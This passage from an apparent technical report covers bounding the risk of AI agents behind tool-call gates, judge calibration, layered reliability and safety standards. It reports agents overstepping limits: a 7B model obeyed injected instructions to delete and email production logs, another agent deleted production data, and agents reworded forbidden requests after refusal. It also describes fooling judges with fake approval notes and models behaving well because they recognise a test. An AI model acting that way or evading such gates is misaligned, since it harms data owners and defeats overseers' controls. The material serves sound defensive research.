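The true probability of any one outcome can then be up to β/2 above its observed share. Suppose a call can end safely or unsafely, and the logs contain 10,000 uses of it, all safe. With 20 pairs and δ = 5%, β is 0.037, so the call might end unsafely up to 1.8% of the time. Dividing the error the same way, the exact method would give a bound of 0.06%. The formula is much looser for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality is.

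The engineer has to choose n before looking at the logs, since earlier results affect which calls the agent makes next. If the logs contain fewer than n uses of a call in some state, the method assumes that the call could lead to any of its listed outcomes with any probability.

The gate is a list of permitted calls for each state. To bound the risk, the method works backwards from the end of the episode. With no calls left, the risk V_0 is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. With j calls left, it is

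V_j(s) = max over permitted calls, max over plausible distributions q, of Σ q(s′) V_(j−1)(s′)

The first maximum assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous call the gate permits, and the second assumes that the environment is as dangerous as is consistent with the logs. If the call in the example is the only risky one, the bound is 1.8% with one call left, 3.6% with two (1.8% plus 98.2% of 1.8%) and 17% with ten.

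If the bound is above the organisation's limit, an algorithm removes permitted calls one at a time until the bound is low enough, starting where possible with calls that the task rarely needs. A gate that permits only halting always meets the limit, so the search always finds a gate that meets it, though that gate may be useless. The same logs can be used to choose and certify the gate, because the confidence sets cover all the pairs at once.

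With 95% confidence over the draw of the logs, every agent that acts through the gate has at most the stated probability of causing harm, so an organisation can replace the model without recomputing the bound. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar worst case, bounding the risk of an action by the most cautious theory that remains plausible given the data.

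### Hazards that never appeared in the logs

In the file-system test, the logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that always worked safely. The environment contained two routes to harm, and neither appeared in the logs. Baheri and Wei built several gates from the same data and set an adversarial controller against each:

| Gate | Certified risk | Risk with adversarial controller | Pairs of state and call forbidden |
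|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (treats observed frequencies as exact) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Forbids calls seen fewer than 10 times in a state | None given | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Robust (the method above) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The plug-in method assigned zero probability to every hazard that didn't appear in the logs, so it certified zero risk and blocked no calls, and the adversary always caused harm. The robust method treated the same gaps in the logs as uncertainty and blocked the calls that might have led to harm. A competent agent completed its task 99% of the time with any of these gates in place.

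The robust gate's success depends on the lists of possible outcomes, which an engineer has to supply. Even with 4,000 observations, a call that had never caused harm would get a worst-case probability of about 3% if harm were on its list. A certified risk of 0.00 is therefore largely due to lists that rule harm out. If a list omits something that a call can do, the guarantee fails.

Baheri and Wei also tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. Across 100 independent sets of 12,000 logged episodes, the true worst-case risk was always below the certified bound. The risk averaged 0.8%, and the bound averaged 7.4%.

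Seven controllers then ran behind the file-system gate: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two temperature settings each. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the gate, the controllers' rates of harmful episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7%, while with it they caused no harm in any of the 1,050 episodes.

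The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had followed the hidden instruction to the end in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The gate blocked the deletion in all 39, and the model's task success stayed at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's task success at the lower temperature rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

Baheri and Wei still report only the upper bounds that these counts support. By the rule of three, these are 2% for each controller's rate of harm and 0.29% for the average of the seven. The bounds are worth reporting beside the certificate because the certificate depends on the Markov assumption and the outcome lists, and a run without harm cannot prove either. The sampled bounds do not depend on either, but they cover only these controllers on this mix of tasks. The 0.29% bound applies only to the average,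 since one controller could have a rate of 2% and the other six a rate of zero. For attacked episodes alone, 39 runs without harm give a bound of 7.4% per controller.

The Markov assumption is the weakest part. If the rest of the transcript can shift the distribution of the next state by up to η, measured in the same way as β, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 for an episode of T calls. With ten calls, an η of 0.01 adds five percentage points. The largest shift in the file-system logs was 0.08, which would add about 40. Chance alone could produce shifts of up to 0.20 in that much data, so the observed shift isn't evidence of a problem, but η could still be too large to ignore. When Baheri and Wei deliberately deleted the confirmation predicate, the check for such shifts flagged 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data to test. They conclude that the check can refute a set of predicates but never certify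 one.

### Predicates that are only probably right

A certificate of this kind assumes that the truth values of the predicates are known. If a detector decides whether an email contains personal data, the calculation must also account for the detector's errors. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on each detector's error rate, then combines the bounds without assuming that the errors are independent.

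Suppose the shop runs two detectors on every outgoing email and blocks the email if either one flags it. In separate tests, each detector caught all of 100 emails that contained personal data. If the shop splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two bounds, each detector's miss rate is at most 3.6%. An email with personal data gets out only if both detectors miss it. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.13%, but only if the misses are independent. If both detectors fail on card numbers written out in words, they may miss the same emails, and the true rate could be as high as 3.6%.

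For any two events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, however they are related,

P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂

The second detector therefore does not lower the bound, although it may well catch more leaks in practice. For it to count toward the bound, the shop has to test the two detectors together as a single system. If the pair let through none of 3,000 emails with personal data, the upper bound on their joint miss rate would be 0.1%.

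Whether errors are independent matters much less when one error is enough to cause a leak. If an email has two attachments, and each has a 3.6% chance of containing personal data that nobody noticed, the chance that at least one does is 7.1% if the errors are independent and 7.2% in the worst case.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example with both kinds of step. An agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and emails the merged file to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing. The redacted file is sensitive only if A was sensitive and the tool failed, which has a probability of at most 10%. Adding B raises the worst-case risk to 30%, compared with 27.2% if the events are independent. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email if it used the worst case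 and send it if it assumed independence. Redacting the file twice with the same tool would not help, because the tool would probably miss the same data again.

For longer episodes, the system turns the agent's calls into a graph in which each new fact depends on at most two earlier ones. The exact worst case is a maximum over all joint distributions that fit the known probabilities. Computing it requires considering every combination of true and false facts, so the work doubles with each additional fact. The system instead tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Every real joint distribution satisfies these looser requirements, so the new maximum is at least as high as the exact worst case and is still a valid upper bound.

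They compared this bound with an estimate that assumed independence, using sequences of shell commands short enough to calculate the worst case exactly. At three different risk limits, the independence estimate missed between 4% and 17% of the sequences that should have been blocked according to the exact worst-case calculation, while their method missed none. The error probabilities were random numbers. The experiment shows that the approximation is close and takes about a fifth of a second, but it does not measure how many real leaks the method would prevent.

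The method has two limitations for agents. Its bound grows with the length of the episode, so merging 50 files with a 2% risk each brings it to 100%, compared with 64% if the risks were independent. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot influence the detectors' errors, so it does not cover attackers who disguise data to evade detection.

### Calibrating a judge to a risk limit

The shop can adjust the judge until the risk is low enough, instead of measuring its miss rate and accepting the result. Ray considers a language model that scores each proposed call for risk, and a gate that blocks any call scoring at or above a threshold. The aim is a threshold that keeps the probability of a violation in an episode below a limit δ.

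The shop collects n calls that are known to break the rule, has the judge score them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If an episode has at most H calls, the threshold is the score at position

⌊(n + 1) × δ/H⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the result is zero, the gate has to block everything.

This works if the violations in the sample and those in deployment are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. A new violation is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it scores below the threshold, and so gets through, is at most δ/H. There are at most H chances for this to happen in an episode, so the total risk is at most δ. As with the Bonferroni correction, the calls within an episode need not be independent.

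Dividing by H increases the number of examples needed. For a 5% limit and episodes of 20 calls, the permitted miss rate per call is 0.25%, so the shop needs at least 399 examples of violations before the gate can allow anything. Ray also gives a version that ranks whole episodes by their lowest-scoring violation. It avoids the division and needs only 19 episodes, but those episodes must be exchangeable with entire episodes in deployment.

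The guarantee is also weaker than a confidence bound, because it holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 19 violations, one call per episode and a 5% limit, the threshold is the lowest score in the sample. About 38% of such samples would give the gate a true miss rate above 5%, but others would give it a rate far enough below 5% to keep the average within the limit. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the shop would need to set the threshold at the lowest of 59 scores, for the same reason that it needs 59 clean episodes to show that the violation rate is at most 5%.

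Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, treating each as a single decision. Each calibration sample contained half of the 35 violations. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives position zero for a sample that small, so every judge's threshold blocked everything, regardless of the judge's quality. At δ = 0.10, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

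Attackers break the exchangeability assumption. When Ray added a short note to each violation saying that an administrator had approved it, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. If an attacker can raise the miss rate per call by at most η, the risk for the episode is at most δ + Hη. With H = 20 calls, an η of 5 percentage points is enough to raise this bound to 100%.

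### Why tests without the gate do not predict behaviour with it

A refusal changes what the agent does next. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden refund in 1% of conversations when there is no gate, and a judge misses 5% of forbidden refunds. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted residual rate of 0.05%. But if the agent makes up to four attempts, rewording the request after each refusal, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the judge, one succeeds in 18.5% of those conversations. The residual rate is then 0.19%, nearly four times the prediction.

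Ray proves that no analysis of ungated tests can solve this problem in general. Two agents can behave identically without a gate. Each sometimes starts with a forbidden call and, if that call goes through, follows it with a harmless one. When a gate blocks the first call, one agent gives up, but the other may propose a new violation. The ungated transcripts and the judge's scores are the same for both agents, yet keeping the second one safe requires more blocking.

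In live experiments on AgentDojo, Ray ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through 949 episodes containing attacks, first without a gate and then with a gate based on a 3-billion-parameter judge. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the side effects were large. The gate blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In 560 episodes involving office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the gate, yet the gate cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a drop from 45 that could be due to chance. Both thresholds were fixed in advance, so these runs don't test the calibration guarantee.

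A second set of runs compared each of 389 episodes with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the other gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to agents that took a different path after a refusal, but some may be noise. Two ungated runs of the same 389 episodes produced 45 and 38 successful attacks, so at least seven outcomes differed between runs even without a gate.

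The shop therefore has to measure the residual rate with the gate switched on. A calibration sample should also include calls that agents proposed after a refusal, since a reworded violation may get a lower score than the original.

### Multiplying the agent's rate by the doubt about the gate

Testing the combined system is difficult because very low rates are hard to measure. Nuclear engineers had the same problem at the Sizewell B power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, and assessors would accept only a modest claim about its reliability. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults. Prompted by this case, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed how to combine a failure rate for one system with a probability that the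 other is imperfect.

"Perfect" here means that the channel will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. The whole system fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion, and a perfect channel never does. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect one, namely that it fails whenever the first channel does. If p_A is the first channel's failure rate and p_B is the probability that the second is imperfect, then

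P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a forbidden refund in 0.1% of conversations, and the shop thinks there is a 5% chance that its gate has any flaw that could let one through. The chance that a conversation ends in a forbidden refund is then at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 60,000 clean conversations, while supporting the agent's 0.1% rate takes 2,995.

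With 100,000 conversations a month, the bound allows an average of five violations, but the shop should not expect to see five. There is a 95% chance that the gate is perfect and there are no violations, and a 5% chance that it is flawed and there are up to about 100 violations every month.

Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates does not apply here. Two failure rates can be correlated because some situations are difficult for both channels. Whether the gate is imperfect is a property of the gate as a whole and does not vary between conversations, so a difficult conversation cannot make the gate more likely to be imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, describe two urns. One holds all the situations the system might face, and the other holds all the programs the developers might have written for the second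 channel. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

This independence holds only when p_A and p_B are known. The shop is unsure of both, and its doubts may be connected. If the agent fails more often than expected, the shop may suspect that the policy is harder to interpret than it thought, and so trust the gate less.

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule for connected doubts, summarised as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the shop is 95% confident that p_A is at most 0.1% and 90% confident that p_B is at most 5%, it can be 85% confident that the product is at most 0.005%.

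Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to add a term C for the probability of a mistake common to both channels, and to assume that such a mistake makes the system fail every time. In their example, C is 0.00001, the failure rate is 0.001 and the probability of imperfection is 0.01, which gives a total of about 0.00002. C can easily be the largest part of the total. If the shop thought there was a 1% chance that its prompt and its specification misread the policy in the same way, the bound would rise from 0.005% to about 1%.

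An agent with a gate is closer to a system in which a simple monitor watches a complex one. For that kind of system, they replace C with the rate of failures caused by shared components. The order record is one such component, because both the agent and the gate read it. If a wrong record leads to a forbidden refund in one conversation in 10,000, the bound is 0.01% + 0.005% = 0.015%, and two thirds of it comes from wrong records.

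### Whether an agent and its gate meet the conditions

The gate must have a real chance of enforcing the written rule perfectly, because once somebody finds a flaw, p_B is 1 and the bound equals the agent's own rate. Both of the customer-service gates in *NOMOS* let violations through, so neither would qualify without repairs and a fresh assessment. A gate that compares a refund's destination with two database fields is a much better candidate than one compiled from a whole policy.

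A gate that relies on a detector does not qualify. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitored property matches the event of interest better in some cases than in others, so the monitor has a failure rate and cannot be classed as a whole as either perfect or imperfect. They describe a monitor on an Airbus A300 that treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. In 1997, one of these aircraft stalled and did roll that fast. The monitor, working exactly as specified, reset the electronics, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

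The shop should measure the agent's rate, p_A, with the gate switched on, because refusals can change what the agent does next. A reactor shuts down when either channel requests it, but an agent can carry on after a refusal. Repeated attempts after a correct refusal don't invalidate the bound, which already assumes that a flawed gate lets the first violation through. Wrongful refusals can invalidate it, since they may lead an agent that was following the rule to propose something forbidden. The shop should count every conversation in which the agent proposes a forbidden refund, including those where the gate blocks it.

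It is also hard to justify a number for p_B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1% and 0.01% credible for thoroughly verified software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A long record without failures doesn't settle the matter, because a gate with a very low failure rate would produce the same record. Zhao and colleagues therefore relax the requirement from perfection to a failure rate of at most ε, which changes the bound to

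ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the probability that the gate's failure rate is above ε. If ε is one in a million, the shop's bound rises only from 0.0050% to 0.0051%. This version would suit a gate that might fail once in a very long time because of a rare solver bug.

If a fraudster can make the agent propose a forbidden refund every time, p_A is 1 and the bound is 5%, the chance that the gate has a flaw.

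## Deciding when a measured rate can replace an enforced constraint

Enforcing a constraint costs money and blocks some legitimate work, so an organisation may prefer to test its agent and accept the violation rate it finds. This is reasonable only if seven conditions hold. If one fails, the organisation can suffer far more harm than it planned for, even if its measured bound on the violation rate is correct.

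### What goes wrong without each condition

A measured rate can replace an enforced constraint only if the organisation can run enough tests to show that the rate is tolerable. The organisation that accepted a 5% annual chance of a database deletion needed a rate below about one in 234,000 episodes. Showing this takes about 700,000 clean episodes, or 58 years of its normal workload. Stopping after 3,000 clean episodes would not rule out a rate of 12 deletions a year.

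A measured rate can replace an enforced constraint only if each violation does limited harm that the organisation can repair. Suppose 999 violations in 1,000 cost $200 each and the other costs $2 million. The average is about $2,200, but if testing turns up ten violations, there is a 99% chance that all ten are $200 cases. The organisation would then underestimate its expected losses by a factor of eleven, even with a perfect estimate of the violation rate.

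A measured rate can replace an enforced constraint only if deployment resembles the tests. Suppose the shop's agent behaves like Qwen3.5-9B in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, and the tests leave out look-alike requests. The shop would expect about 500 violations in 100,000 sessions, but would get about 23,000 if every real session contained a look-alike request.

A measured rate can replace an enforced constraint only if nobody is choosing inputs to cause violations. If someone posts a working refund trick online and 500 people use it, the shop has 500 extra violations, even though its estimate for ordinary customers was right.

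The organisation has to notice violations in use as well as in tests. Suppose an update raises the rate of forbidden refunds to 5% of conversations. With 100,000 conversations a month and $80 lost on each forbidden refund, the shop loses about $13,000 a day until somebody notices.

A measured rate can replace an enforced constraint only while the system stays fixed, and an organisation may not know when it has changed. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGENT-RISK* that old logs stop being representative after an unannounced change to a tool, the serving software or the model offered under the same name.

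Finally, violations must not occur in many conversations at once. All of the shop's conversations use the same model, prompt and database. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 the database returns an empty payment field, and the agent breaks the rule in every conversation that day. The long-run rate is 0.1%, the same as if there were about three violations every day, but the shop typically has none for years and then 3,333 in one day. Agents that share a workspace can also fail together. When Zhao and colleagues had one copy of an agent take over another's unfinished work, both copies broke the policy in four times as many runs as they would have if they had failed independently.

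### Where a larger sample helps

| Condition | Can more test episodes make up for its absence? |
|---|---|
| Testing can reach the rate | Yes, as far as the budget allows |
| Tests detect violations | Partly: a checker known to catch half of them requires twice as many clean episodes |
| Deployment resembles the tests | Partly: the extra episodes must come from the missing situations |
| The system stays fixed | Only by repeating the test after each change |
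| Violations don't strike together | Only by testing under many separate circumstances |
| Nobody selects inputs | No |
| Harm is limited and repairable | No |

In the example of the empty payment field, 3,000 clean conversations on one normal day are a sample of one day. To show by sampling alone that bad days make up less than 0.1% of all days, the shop would need to test on 2,995 separate days, over more than eight years. The shop would do better to cause the fault deliberately in a test.

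An organisation can sometimes meet a missing condition by enforcing something simpler than the rule. For example, it can limit refunds without formally stating its returns policy. A daily cap on refunds per customer limits what one fraudster can take from one account, and a switch that suspends all refunds when the hourly total is unusually high limits the damage from a shared fault.

### Comparing the costs

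When the conditions hold, the choice is mostly a matter of cost. Over a given period, a gate is worth adding if

exposure × violation rate × loss > exposure × share wrongly blocked × value lost + cost of the gate

Suppose the shop expects 100,000 episodes and has a 0.1% upper bound on the violation rate. A gate would cost $5,000 and wrongly block 2% of episodes, and each wrong block would cost $5.

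| | Violation costs $200 | Violation costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from violations without a gate | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss from wrongful blocking | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the gate | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost with the gate | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Gate | No gate |

With or without the gate, the shop's costs are the same when a violation costs $150. If a violation costs $200, the gate saves 20 cents per episode and wastes 10, so it pays for itself after 50,000 episodes. If a violation costs $50, the gate saves only 5 cents per episode and still wastes 10, so it loses the shop more money with each episode.

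The formula is accurate only if the gate prevents every violation. If a fifth still get through, roughly the share that got past the retail gate in *NOMOS*, the gate saves $16,000 instead of $20,000 and is barely worth its cost.

The calculation also treats an upper bound as the expected rate. After 3,000 clean episodes, the uniform prior gives an expected rate of about 0.033%, so the expected loss at $200 per violation is about $6,700. On that figure, the shop shouldn't buy the gate, which costs $15,000 in total. A cautious shop may still prefer to use the bound, but more tests can often settle the decision. Another 3,000 episodes would cost $600 at the token prices assumed earlier. If all were clean, they would lower the bound to 0.05% and the worst plausible loss to $10,000, which is also less than the cost of the gate.

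This comparison fails for catastrophic harm. Suppose a violation destroys records worth $50 million. With a bound of 0.1%, the formula gives a loss of $5 billion over 100,000 episodes. With ten times as many clean tests it gives $500 million, so the answer depends mainly on how much testing the organisation has done. Even a known rate doesn't help much. At one violation per million episodes, the expected loss over the same period is about $5 million, but the organisation will probably lose nothing, and it has about a 10% chance of losing at least $50 million. If that would bankrupt it, it won't survive long enough for its losses to average out. And if the records belong to other people, the organisation is weighing its own savings against somebody else's loss.

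### Three rules

The refund rule should have a gate. Fraudsters choose their inputs, so a rate measured on ordinary customers doesn't apply to them. The rule is also easy to enforce, because two database fields are enough to decide almost every case. If each forbidden refund costs $80 and 0.1% of episodes produce one, a $5,000 gate would pay for itself within 100,000 episodes as long as it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.6% of them, at a cost of $5 per wrongful block. The shop should still sample its refunds to check that the gate's specification matches the policy.

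For a rule against misleading promises, a measured rate is the best the shop can get. The agent breaks the rule in an ordinary reply, so there may be no tool call to block, and nobody has a reliable formal definition of "misleading". Relying on a measured rate is tolerable here if the shop can afford to honour or correct the promises its agent makes. If reviewers are known to catch 90% of misleading promises, the shop needs about 665 clean conversations instead of 598 to bound the rate at 0.5%.

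Some customers will try to coax a promise out of the agent, so the shop should also enforce whatever parts of the rule it can. For example, it can have software insert the official refund terms into the conversation, and require a person to approve any compensation above a fixed amount. The shop then relies on the measured rate only for the parts of the rule it can't enforce.

An agent that reads untrusted text, such as emails or web pages, shouldn't be able to delete anything irreversibly on its own authority. A hidden instruction can make it attempt a deletion every time, the loss is permanent, and the tolerable rate may be too low to test. The simplest constraint is to give the agent no credentials for permanent deletion. Another is to have its delete tool move files to a store that keeps them for 30 days and that the agent can't empty. Mistaken deletions can then be reversed, and the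 organisation can reasonably measure how often the agent deletes the wrong file. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data.

### The dispute over what to demand

Some researchers want far stronger assurance for powerful AI than any test could give. In an approach called guaranteed safe AI, a developer would supply a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof, which others could check, that the system satisfies the specification in that model. David Dalrymple, a leading advocate, launched a programme with a similar approach at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million.

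One argument for guarantees is that testing can fail against adversaries. However many tests a developer runs, an attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, and a deceptive model may behave well because it has recognised a test. A proof that covers all inputs closes both gaps, however capable the attacker or the model is. It could also help parties who don't trust each other reach an agreement, because a regulator or a rival company could check the proof independently.

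Critics object that proofs apply to mathematical models, while the harms that matter most happen in the physical world. Companies don't ship self-driving cars with a proof that they will never crash. Engineers formally verified the design of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing computer, but not the landing itself. One analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

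Proving safety is even harder in biology. Advocates of formal verification have suggested proving that a DNA synthesis machine will not produce anything harmful. In 2022, the leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes of one deliberately minimal cell's life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what the proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It supports verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

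Advocates reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. They think the most useful targets are infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. A small trusted checker could then accept code from an untrusted AI whenever the code came with a valid proof. Critics answer that a perfectly verified program can still damage something outside the model it was verified against. A series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger a bug in someone else's database that no specification could list because nobody had found it.

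The ARIA programme has since moved towards software. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes its original aim as a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity because AI had advanced faster than it expected. These reasons don't show that guarantees fail in physical systems, but the objection about specifications is weakest in software.

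The two sides also agree on more than the argument suggests. Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the work of finding proofs, so trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Ammann also accepts that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the actual system they are using.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, prefer yes-or-no guarantees where these are achievable, but argue that the guarantee for a whole system should be probabilistic. They propose separate checks on whether a plan follows the policy, whether the system is certified for current conditions, and whether each movement is physically safe. If each check holds with 99% probability, all three hold together with at least 97% probability, however their failures are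 related.

One of their reasons is that a language model's randomness makes yes-or-no certification of the whole system ill-defined. This is persuasive for outcomes in the world, but the proof for Agent-C showed that it doesn't apply to the calls that pass through a gate.

For rules about tool calls, whether a measured rate can replace an enforced constraint depends on how much of the harm a specification can capture. A specification can capture nearly all of the harm from a refund to the wrong account, so it is reasonable to ask for a guarantee. It captures very little of the harm from misleading promises, so proving that an agent meets the specification would not show that the agent avoids misleading people.

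### What safety standards accept

Engineers in older industries have had to make the same choice. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, sets a limit for each level of severity:

| Severity of the failure | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as physical distress to passengers, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
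| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

When a failure would be catastrophic, aircraft designers must do more than show that its probability is low. They must also assume that any single component can fail "regardless of its probability" and show that the aircraft survives. Several failures with a common cause count as one unless the designer can show that they are independent. By this standard, an agent and a second model that checks its work would probably count as a single component if both were built on the same language model.

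The FAA accepts exhaustive testing as a way to find design errors in simple systems. When a complex system has too many states to test, designers can instead use development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code. The process must be more rigorous when the possible harm is worse.

Past operation is limited evidence of safety in a new setting. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lets a company use a product's service history to meet some of the standard's objectives. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), an FAA-sponsored study, turned the existing guidance into a series of questions. The company has to compare the product's configuration, inputs, functions and data exchange in the old and new settings, and check whether the new environment is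 harsher. Most paths through the questions end with the company discarding the service history. The history of an agent whose model changes every few months would seldom be usable either.

Nuclear engineers have estimated software reliability more readily. Ashmore notes that they did so for the protection software at Sizewell B in the 1990s, but doubts that standards will ever require such estimates, since many kinds of software don't allow them. Leaving the estimate out can hide the main risk. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup once in 100. If the analyst enters an implausibly tiny failure rate for the program, C looks like the main problem. But if the program really fails once in 100 uses, and its failures are independent of the backup's, both fail together once in 10,000 uses, ten times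 as often as C. An organisation that enters zero for its gate's failure rate can make the same mistake.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns. For systems that act only occasionally, its four safety levels range from fewer than one failure in 10 demands to fewer than one in 10,000. It also allows a "proven in use" argument, but only for a specific configuration with relevant operating experience. Testing can demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 but not the one in a billion required in aviation, which helps explain why aviation relies heavily on design rules.

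### Which changes void which claim

| Change | Measured claim | Enforced claim |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or sampling settings | Void until retested | Stands |
| New tool | Void until retested | Stands only if the specification and gate cover the tool |
| Different mix of customers or tasks | Void, unless the shop can bound the effect | Stands |
| New wording of the rule | Void until someone rescores the transcripts, or retests if the agent's prompt changes too | Void for the new rule until someone updates the specification |
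| New database or record format | Void until retested | Void until someone rechecks the predicates |
| New version of the gate or solver | Void for tests run with the gate on | Void until someone rechecks the code |

Bensalem and colleagues make a similar distinction for their layered design. If the model changes, the structure of assumptions and guarantees carries over, but the organisation has to re-estimate every probability from new runs. A gated agent's old residual rate also stops applying when the model changes, because the new model may get through different gaps in the gate.

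Frequent retesting brings back the problem of multiple looks. If a team tests several candidate versions and deploys the first one that passes, the chance of deploying a bad version is higher than the 5% error rate of a single test.

### Monitoring the rate in use

Between changes, the shop can audit a random sample of real conversations. The sequential test from earlier works here as an alarm. Suppose the shop has claimed a rate of at most 0.1% and wants to know quickly if it rises to 1%. It starts each month with a score of 1. A clean conversation multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, and a violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. The alarm goes off at 20, which works out as a simple rule:

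| Violation | Raises the alarm if it comes by audited conversation |
|---|---|
| Second | 179 |
| Third | 435 |
| Fourth | 690 |
| Fifth | 946 |

If the true rate is still 0.1% or lower, the chance of a false alarm in any month is at most 5%. If the rate has risen to 1%, an audit of 1,000 conversations will raise the alarm more than 95% of the time.

An audit like this is poor at catching a single fraudster. If the shop audits 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, someone who gets 20 forbidden refunds in a month has an 82% chance of not appearing in the sample. The shop can detect forbidden refunds much better by comparing every refund with the order records each night. It has no similar check for misleading promises, so customer complaints are an important second source of evidence.

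A gate needs monitoring too, since a gate that has silently stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to block. For hidden failures that designers can't eliminate, the FAA accepts a limit of 1/1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could go unnoticed. Under that limit, if a gate silently fails once in 1,000 days on average, the shop would have to test it every day, for example by proposing a forbidden refund on a dummy account.

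The gate's log also provides data about the agent with little extra work. Each correct refusal records a violation that the agent attempted in real traffic but that did no harm. A sudden rise in refusals may mean that the model has changed or that someone is probing it.

### Reusing old logs after a change

New tests cost money, so an organisation that changes its gate will want to use the logs it already has. Zhao and colleagues work out when it can. They replay each logged episode and look for the first call that the new gate would have treated differently. There are three possibilities:

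- **The new gate would have allowed every call.** The logged result still applies.
- **The new gate would have ended the episode.** The log shows the harm up to that point, and the organisation has to decide how to value the unfinished task.
- **The new gate would have refused a call and let the agent try again.** The log can't show what the agent would have done next.

The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. When the researchers told the agent about the gate in its prompt, it abandoned tasks more often than one would predict from the old logs.

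Their main test used 7,200 logged episodes of a coding agent working without blocking, and considered two gates that allow retries. They would approve a gate if at most 25% of episodes were harmful and at least 37% succeeded at the task, with 95% confidence in each bound. If a gate would have blocked something in an episode, they restored the agent's workspace from a saved copy and ran only the rest of the episode.

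| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a blocked call | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful episodes, from the old log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harmful episodes, with partial reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harmful episodes, in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The old log was large, but neither decision could be made from it. The partial reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs, using about half the agent calls that a live test would need to decide. The shortcut of treating each refusal as the end of the episode would have put Gate 1 at 24.45% and led to its approval.

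The harm rate that researchers can certify also depends on what the log records. For a gate that ends the episode, the researchers could certify a rate of at most 6.4% when the log included the step at which each harm occurred. Without that detail, the limit was 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the gate would have acted.

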